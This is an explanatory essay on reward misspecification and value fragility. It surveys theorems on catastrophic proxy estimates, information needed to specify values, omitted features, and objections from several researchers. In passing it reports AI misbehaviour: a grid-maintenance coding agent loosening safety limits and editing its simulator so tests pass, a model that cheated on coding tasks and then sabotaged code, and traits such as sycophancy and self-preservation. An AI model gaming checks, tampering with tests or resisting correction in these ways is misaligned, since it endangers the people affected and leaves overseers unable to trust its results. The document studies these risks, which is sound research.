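Cross and colleagues start with a world of N possible outcomes, where V and U both run from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that U equals V on all but a share β of the outcomes, a far stronger guarantee than any real developer gets. They prove that if V varies and no outcome has a V of exactly 1, a catastrophic estimate can meet this guarantee whenever β is at least 1/N. To construct one, they change only the estimate for the worst outcome, setting it to 1. If β is below 1/N, the guarantee permits no errors, so U and V are identical.

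In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| State of the switches | V | Catastrophic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A system that maximizes this estimate crashes the trains, even though the estimate is exactly right about three of the four states. If going straight had a perfect V of 1, a catastrophic estimate would need a second error, scoring that state too low, because otherwise the system might choose it. As long as V takes at least three different values, the number of errors needed is one more than the number of perfect outcomes.

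Thirty switches have over a billion configurations. A test of 10,000 random ones has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a single wrong estimate.

In the continuous version, outcomes are points in a space with any number of dimensions. Training guarantees that the probability of U and V differing by more than a tolerance α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic estimate meets this guarantee by following V closely almost everywhere but having a thin spike at the worst outcome.

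This model doesn't limit how steep the spike can be. Real estimates may be smoother, which protects well against such a spike in very simple worlds but poorly in complicated ones. Suppose neither U nor V can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, and α is 0.1. On a line of length 1, the spike must then cover at least 4.5% of the outcomes, so a modest test would find it. In ten dimensions, a spike under the same limit can cover less than one part in ten million.

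### Counting the estimates that pass

Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown only that catastrophic estimates exist. They describe the spiked estimate as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural estimates that meet a strict guarantee to serve people well. Judging how likely a catastrophe is requires a prior over estimates, meaning a probability for each estimate training might produce.

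The likelihood of extreme divergence depends heavily on the prior. In the railway example, suppose training gets exactly one of the four values wrong, with each equally likely, and replaces it with a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The result is catastrophic only if the error affects the crash and the new number is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1 in 40. A typical error does almost no harm, and on average the state with the highest estimate has a V of 0.825, compared with 0.9 for a perfect estimate and 0.5 for a random choice.

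The same kind of random error does much more damage when there are many more outcomes. Suppose there are a million outcomes, none with a V above 0.9, and training assigns random estimates to a random thousand of them and gets the rest right. About a hundred of the random estimates exceed 0.9, so the highest estimate is almost certainly an error. Choosing the outcome with the highest estimate is then typically no better than choosing at random, even though 99.9% of the estimates are right, but it leads to the very worst outcome only about one time in a million.

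Training doesn't assign values to outcomes at random. Cross and colleagues suggest a prior that favors simple estimates, since there is evidence that machine learning does. But how simple an estimate is depends on the language used to describe it. Describing the spike at the crash takes an extra clause in most languages, though a language could have a short word for it. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language (formally, of a universal Turing machine) can make the probability of a given estimate as large or as small as one likes. Getting a real probability would require finding out which descriptions are short for an actual training process.

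### How much must a designer convey?

Marklund and colleagues do assume a prior, which lets them draw a conclusion about likelihood. In their model, a designer provides some information about what people value, and the agent receives an estimate based on it. The agent then learns everything about its environment and carries out the plan with the highest expected estimate. Under their prior, each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, so one outcome's value can't be used to predict another's. They also assume that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

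For the agent's expected V to reach the threshold T, the estimate must contain at least

D(T, L) / p

bits of information about V. L is the lower reference point, roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D(T, L) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability L. Finally, p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome.

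A simplified case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes fall into a billion groups, only one of which is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. A useful estimate must therefore rank a safe outcome first in every group. Giving each group's top outcome an even chance of being safe takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 billion bits in all. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need over ten thousand times as many comparisons as the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest data set.

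Under these conditions, an estimate with less information leads a sufficiently capable agent to an expected V below the threshold, however the designer produced the estimate. This is a much stronger result than showing that some contrived estimate has this effect.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but couldn't list them all in advance.

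They argue that a safe estimate would need far more than 4 billion bits, because a full description of one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. That overstates the number of bits needed unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The formula gives the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, that takes about 10 bits, however long the full description would be.

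They also prove that limiting the agent can help, a result they call Goldilocks' law. Suppose several uninformed policies look equally good in advance, but some are actually better than others. Then for any positive amount of information, there is an estimate and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. A KL penalty discourages the agent from straying from those policies, much as in chatbot training. This is again only an existence proof, so a developer can't use it to choose a level of optimization, and the improvement could be tiny.

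### Which conditions might a pretrained model escape?

Independence of values is the least realistic condition. If values were independent, learning that people dislike one train crash would give no reason to expect them to dislike another, but language models clearly generalize better than that.

Marklund and colleagues anticipate this objection and extend the theorem to cases where outcomes form groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are. They argue that grouping may help very little, because a group whose outcomes are all equally attainable is no easier to attain than any one of them.

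But some groups are very easy to attain. "The grid runs roughly as it does today" covers countless sequences of weather and demand, and an agent that does nothing will nearly always end up in one of them. For such a group p is close to 1, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem also requires the value of every group to have the same distribution in advance, so it doesn't apply if we already know that ordinary life is better than most ways of arranging the world.

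A pretrained model probably also violates the condition that the estimate contains no information about the environment beyond what V reveals. It learns from text that describes the actual world, including hospitals, laws and ordinary days. An estimate with that knowledge could give low scores to anything very unfamiliar. But the grid example suggests this could fail if an agent preserves everything the estimate checks, such as the outage count and the test results, and changes everything else.

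Text also contains far more information than comparisons do. At roughly five bits per word, a trillion words hold about 5 trillion bits, over a thousand times as many as the simplified case requires. Only a small part of this information concerns what people value, but people write about that constantly. Enough information doesn't guarantee a safe estimate, however. The theorem gives only the minimum amount needed, and developers may fail to base a model's reward on what it learned about human values from text.

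The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes a fixed estimate. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then deploy it without further learning, and such a model may not be maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it could still behave as though it were. They suggest that a system that keeps asking people about outcomes it is unsure of would need less information at the start. They also note that training a model to imitate human actions uses a different kind of objective, one based on the actions themselves rather than their results.

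Independence of values certainly fails for current language models, and the other conditions probably fail in part. The theorem is a serious warning about a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed and poorly informed estimate. But it doesn't give the probability that a particular language model will behave like such an agent.

### When does leaving something out do harm?

An older theorem also seems to imply that harm is nearly inevitable. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, which compete for limited resources. The estimate depends on only some of these features. If an optimizer fully maximizes the estimate, every feature the estimate leaves out falls to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on that feature could be used to raise the estimate instead.

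Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that this doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off. Let V be happiness x plus beauty y, neither of which can be negative, with limited resources:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible world has 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness reaches 4.25 of it and no beauty. This outcome is worse than a starting point with 3 of each but better than one with 2 of each.

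Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness, under which V can fall without limit if the ignored features can go low enough. Neth replies that these features may have a lower limit, as they do here. Compactness also can't hold for any V that has a minimum, such as an approval rating from 0 to 10, although optimization can still lower such a rating.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that the estimate leaves out some feature that is above its minimum today, and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Complete optimization must then end in a world worse than today's. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can use it to check whether an estimate leaves out anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain elsewhere. Many people would probably say that honesty is such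 a feature. Even then, the result applies only to the end of the process and can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins.

A learned estimate is also unlikely to ignore an important feature completely. In Neth's example, an optimizer that gives beauty too little weight does much better than one that gives it none:

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
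| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight loses less than 3% of the attainable V. If a world starts with 3 of each feature, a weight of 0.5 still improves it, but a weight of 0.1 makes it worse.

Cross and colleagues prove a related result for estimates that increase with every feature people value but may trade those features off differently. For any world in which no feature can rise without another falling, some such estimate ranks that world highest, even if people consider it the worst of all such worlds. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet ends up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The theorem allows any trade-off, including absurd ones, so it doesn't show that a slightly wrong trade-off would produce such an outcome.

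### Noses and boredom

*Value fragility* is the belief that small errors in values lead to worthless futures. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in 2009. In his example, someone who lists everything that makes life good but leaves out boredom might get a future that repeats one excellent moment forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this example concerns the wrong kind of error. It shows what happens when one component of human values is missing entirely, but a system that learns from a lot of data tends to make smaller mistakes. Human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace also couldn't think of a concrete value system that is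 close enough to ours to result from extensive training but would still lead to disaster.

Her other argument is that human values are a region, not a point, because reflection could lead different people, or even the same person, to different values. Being governed by an AI system whose values fall inside that region may be no worse than being governed by other people. So the question is whether training gets close enough, not whether it is perfect, and nobody knows how close it needs to get.

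Critics of the comparison with faces reasonably point out that an image generator produces images that resemble its training data, and that nobody asks it for the most face-like image possible. When researchers search for the image that most activates part of a vision network, they often get noise and meaningless patterns unless they add constraints. Grace's defenders can correctly reply that getting good faces doesn't require such a search, but then the safety of learned values depends on how a system uses them.

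John Wentworth also objects that "close" has no single meaning. Two outcomes that a model represents as nearly identical may be very different to people. The catastrophic railway estimate is correct for 75% of the states, but its error on the crash spans the entire scale. Only an estimate that is close at every outcome guarantees a small loss.

In the same discussion, a more optimistic researcher expected models with rich enough data to learn concepts such as "tree" much as people do. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, because people agree far more on what a tree is than on what values are. The optimistic researcher conceded that freezing a model's learned idea of value and then greatly increasing the model's abilities was reasonably likely to go badly, but thought a real system would keep learning.

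### Agents that do not chase a score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the assumption that a capable agent must search for whatever its evaluation rates highest. Suppose a mother wants her child to work hard at school. If the child cares about her rating of his work, he gains from any plan that fools her, so she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for plans that fool her.

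Turner describes values as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in some situations. Someone who likes candy may reach for it on sight, plan a trip to buy it when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy. An agent that can reflect would also avoid thoughts likely to deceive it. If it wants diamonds, it has no reason to choose a plan that merely convinces it that it will get diamonds.

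This is a strong objection to treating every learned value as a target for unlimited search. But Turner grants that an agent that maximizes an imperfect evaluation will exploit it, and best-of-n is designed to maximize one. Training against a reward model also favors high scores, even if the trained model does not reason about its score. The objection therefore applies to how a model acts on the values it has acquired, and gives less reassurance about the process that instills them.

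Reflection also helps only with errors that are errors by the agent's own standards. If a model learned from human ratings to value making people feel good about themselves, flattery wouldn't be a trick by its standards.

Another difficulty is that many small improvements can add up to a very strong search, as in the earlier example of a planner that builds a ten-step plan one step at a time. Turner's sketch of a planner also works by small improvements. It starts with a plan to do nothing, considers five changes at a time, keeps the first that should produce more diamonds, and stops when it can't find an improvement. Turner expects the changes to be sensible, and presents the sketch as incomplete.

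### Do good traits go together at the extremes?

*Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* offers a different reason for hope. Where one success leads to another, extremes occur together far more often than they would by chance. Suppose about 100,000 people in the world are at the top of each field, and success in one field has no connection with success in another. The expected number of people at the top of four fields is then about 10⁻¹¹, but the essay counts four or five such people in history, including Benjamin Franklin. The essay uses this calculation only as a foil, since no one believes the fields are independent. Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding, for example, made him famous, fame got him film roles, and his film career helped him become a governor.

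AI models' abilities tend to rise together, and the essay cites several findings that their dispositions do too. In over 150 evaluations, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that traits such as sycophancy and a wish for self-preservation varied together. Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity, and it was about as harmless as one trained on a long list of rules. After other researchers trained GPT-4o, an older model, on examples of insecure code, its answers to unrelated questions included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. If bad behavior spreads like this, perhaps training a model to be helpful also makes it honest and willing to accept correction.

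Most of this evidence shows that traits are connected, not that strong optimization strengthens the good ones. Sycophancy and self-preservation aren't good traits, and the insecure code result shows harmful behavior spreading. The essay also cites work from 2025 in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks to earn reward, then sabotaged code and cooperated with malicious actors. If a search for high approval scores first finds flattery, connected traits could make the outcome worse than flattery alone.

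The essay says the connection might run in either direction, and says "I don't know" about which direction applies to AI training. To find out, researchers would need to measure whether a model stays honest and correctable as its reward becomes extremely high. Evaluations of ordinary models can't settle this, because a connection found among typical models may weaken, disappear or reverse in heavily optimized ones.

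### How much optimization does it take?

Joe Carlsmith understands value fragility as a claim about extreme optimization, and asks how much the claim depends on the optimization being extreme. If an AI system's goal is to make paperclips, even mild optimization favors different outcomes from the ones people want, since a world that suits people contains few paperclips. Carlsmith thinks such examples are biased toward divergence, because making paperclips is not a slightly wrong version of human values. A more realistic system might try to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a somewhat distorted idea of each. As long as it considers only a limited range of actions, it will often choose much the same actions as a system with the right ideas.

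The earlier example of reassurance, where the estimate is a straight line and V is a curve, shows the effect. If a search can consider replies only up to r = 4, it picks one with a V of 2.4, close to the best possible 2.5. If it uses the same estimate but can go up to r = 15, it picks one with a V of −7.5.

Extreme optimization doesn't harm every goal equally. Carlsmith points out that value fragility is false for some pairs of goals, such as making at least one paperclip and making as many as possible. However hard an agent pursues the second goal, it also achieves the first. On Carlsmith's reading of extremal Goodhart, the best world by one agent's values is worth about as much to another agent as a random universe. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with that outcome, since most random universes would contain little suffering.

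An agent might also care somewhat about how things go by other people's standards. If those people are easy to satisfy, even modest concern could leave them well off. Carlsmith adds that the agent would have to know how to act on this concern effectively, without mixing in its own preferences. That again requires a good estimate of what those people would approve of.

It is uncertain whether powerful AI systems will optimize to an extreme degree. The usual argument is that a sufficiently intelligent agent with any goal will do so. Carlsmith wonders whether agents can differ in how intensely they want something as well as in how much power they have to get it. If so, a very capable agent might not push everything to the limit. When an agent has only an estimate of V, stopping early can lead to a better future than continuing. The objection that a less optimized future is by definition a worse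 one is true if the agent is optimizing V itself.
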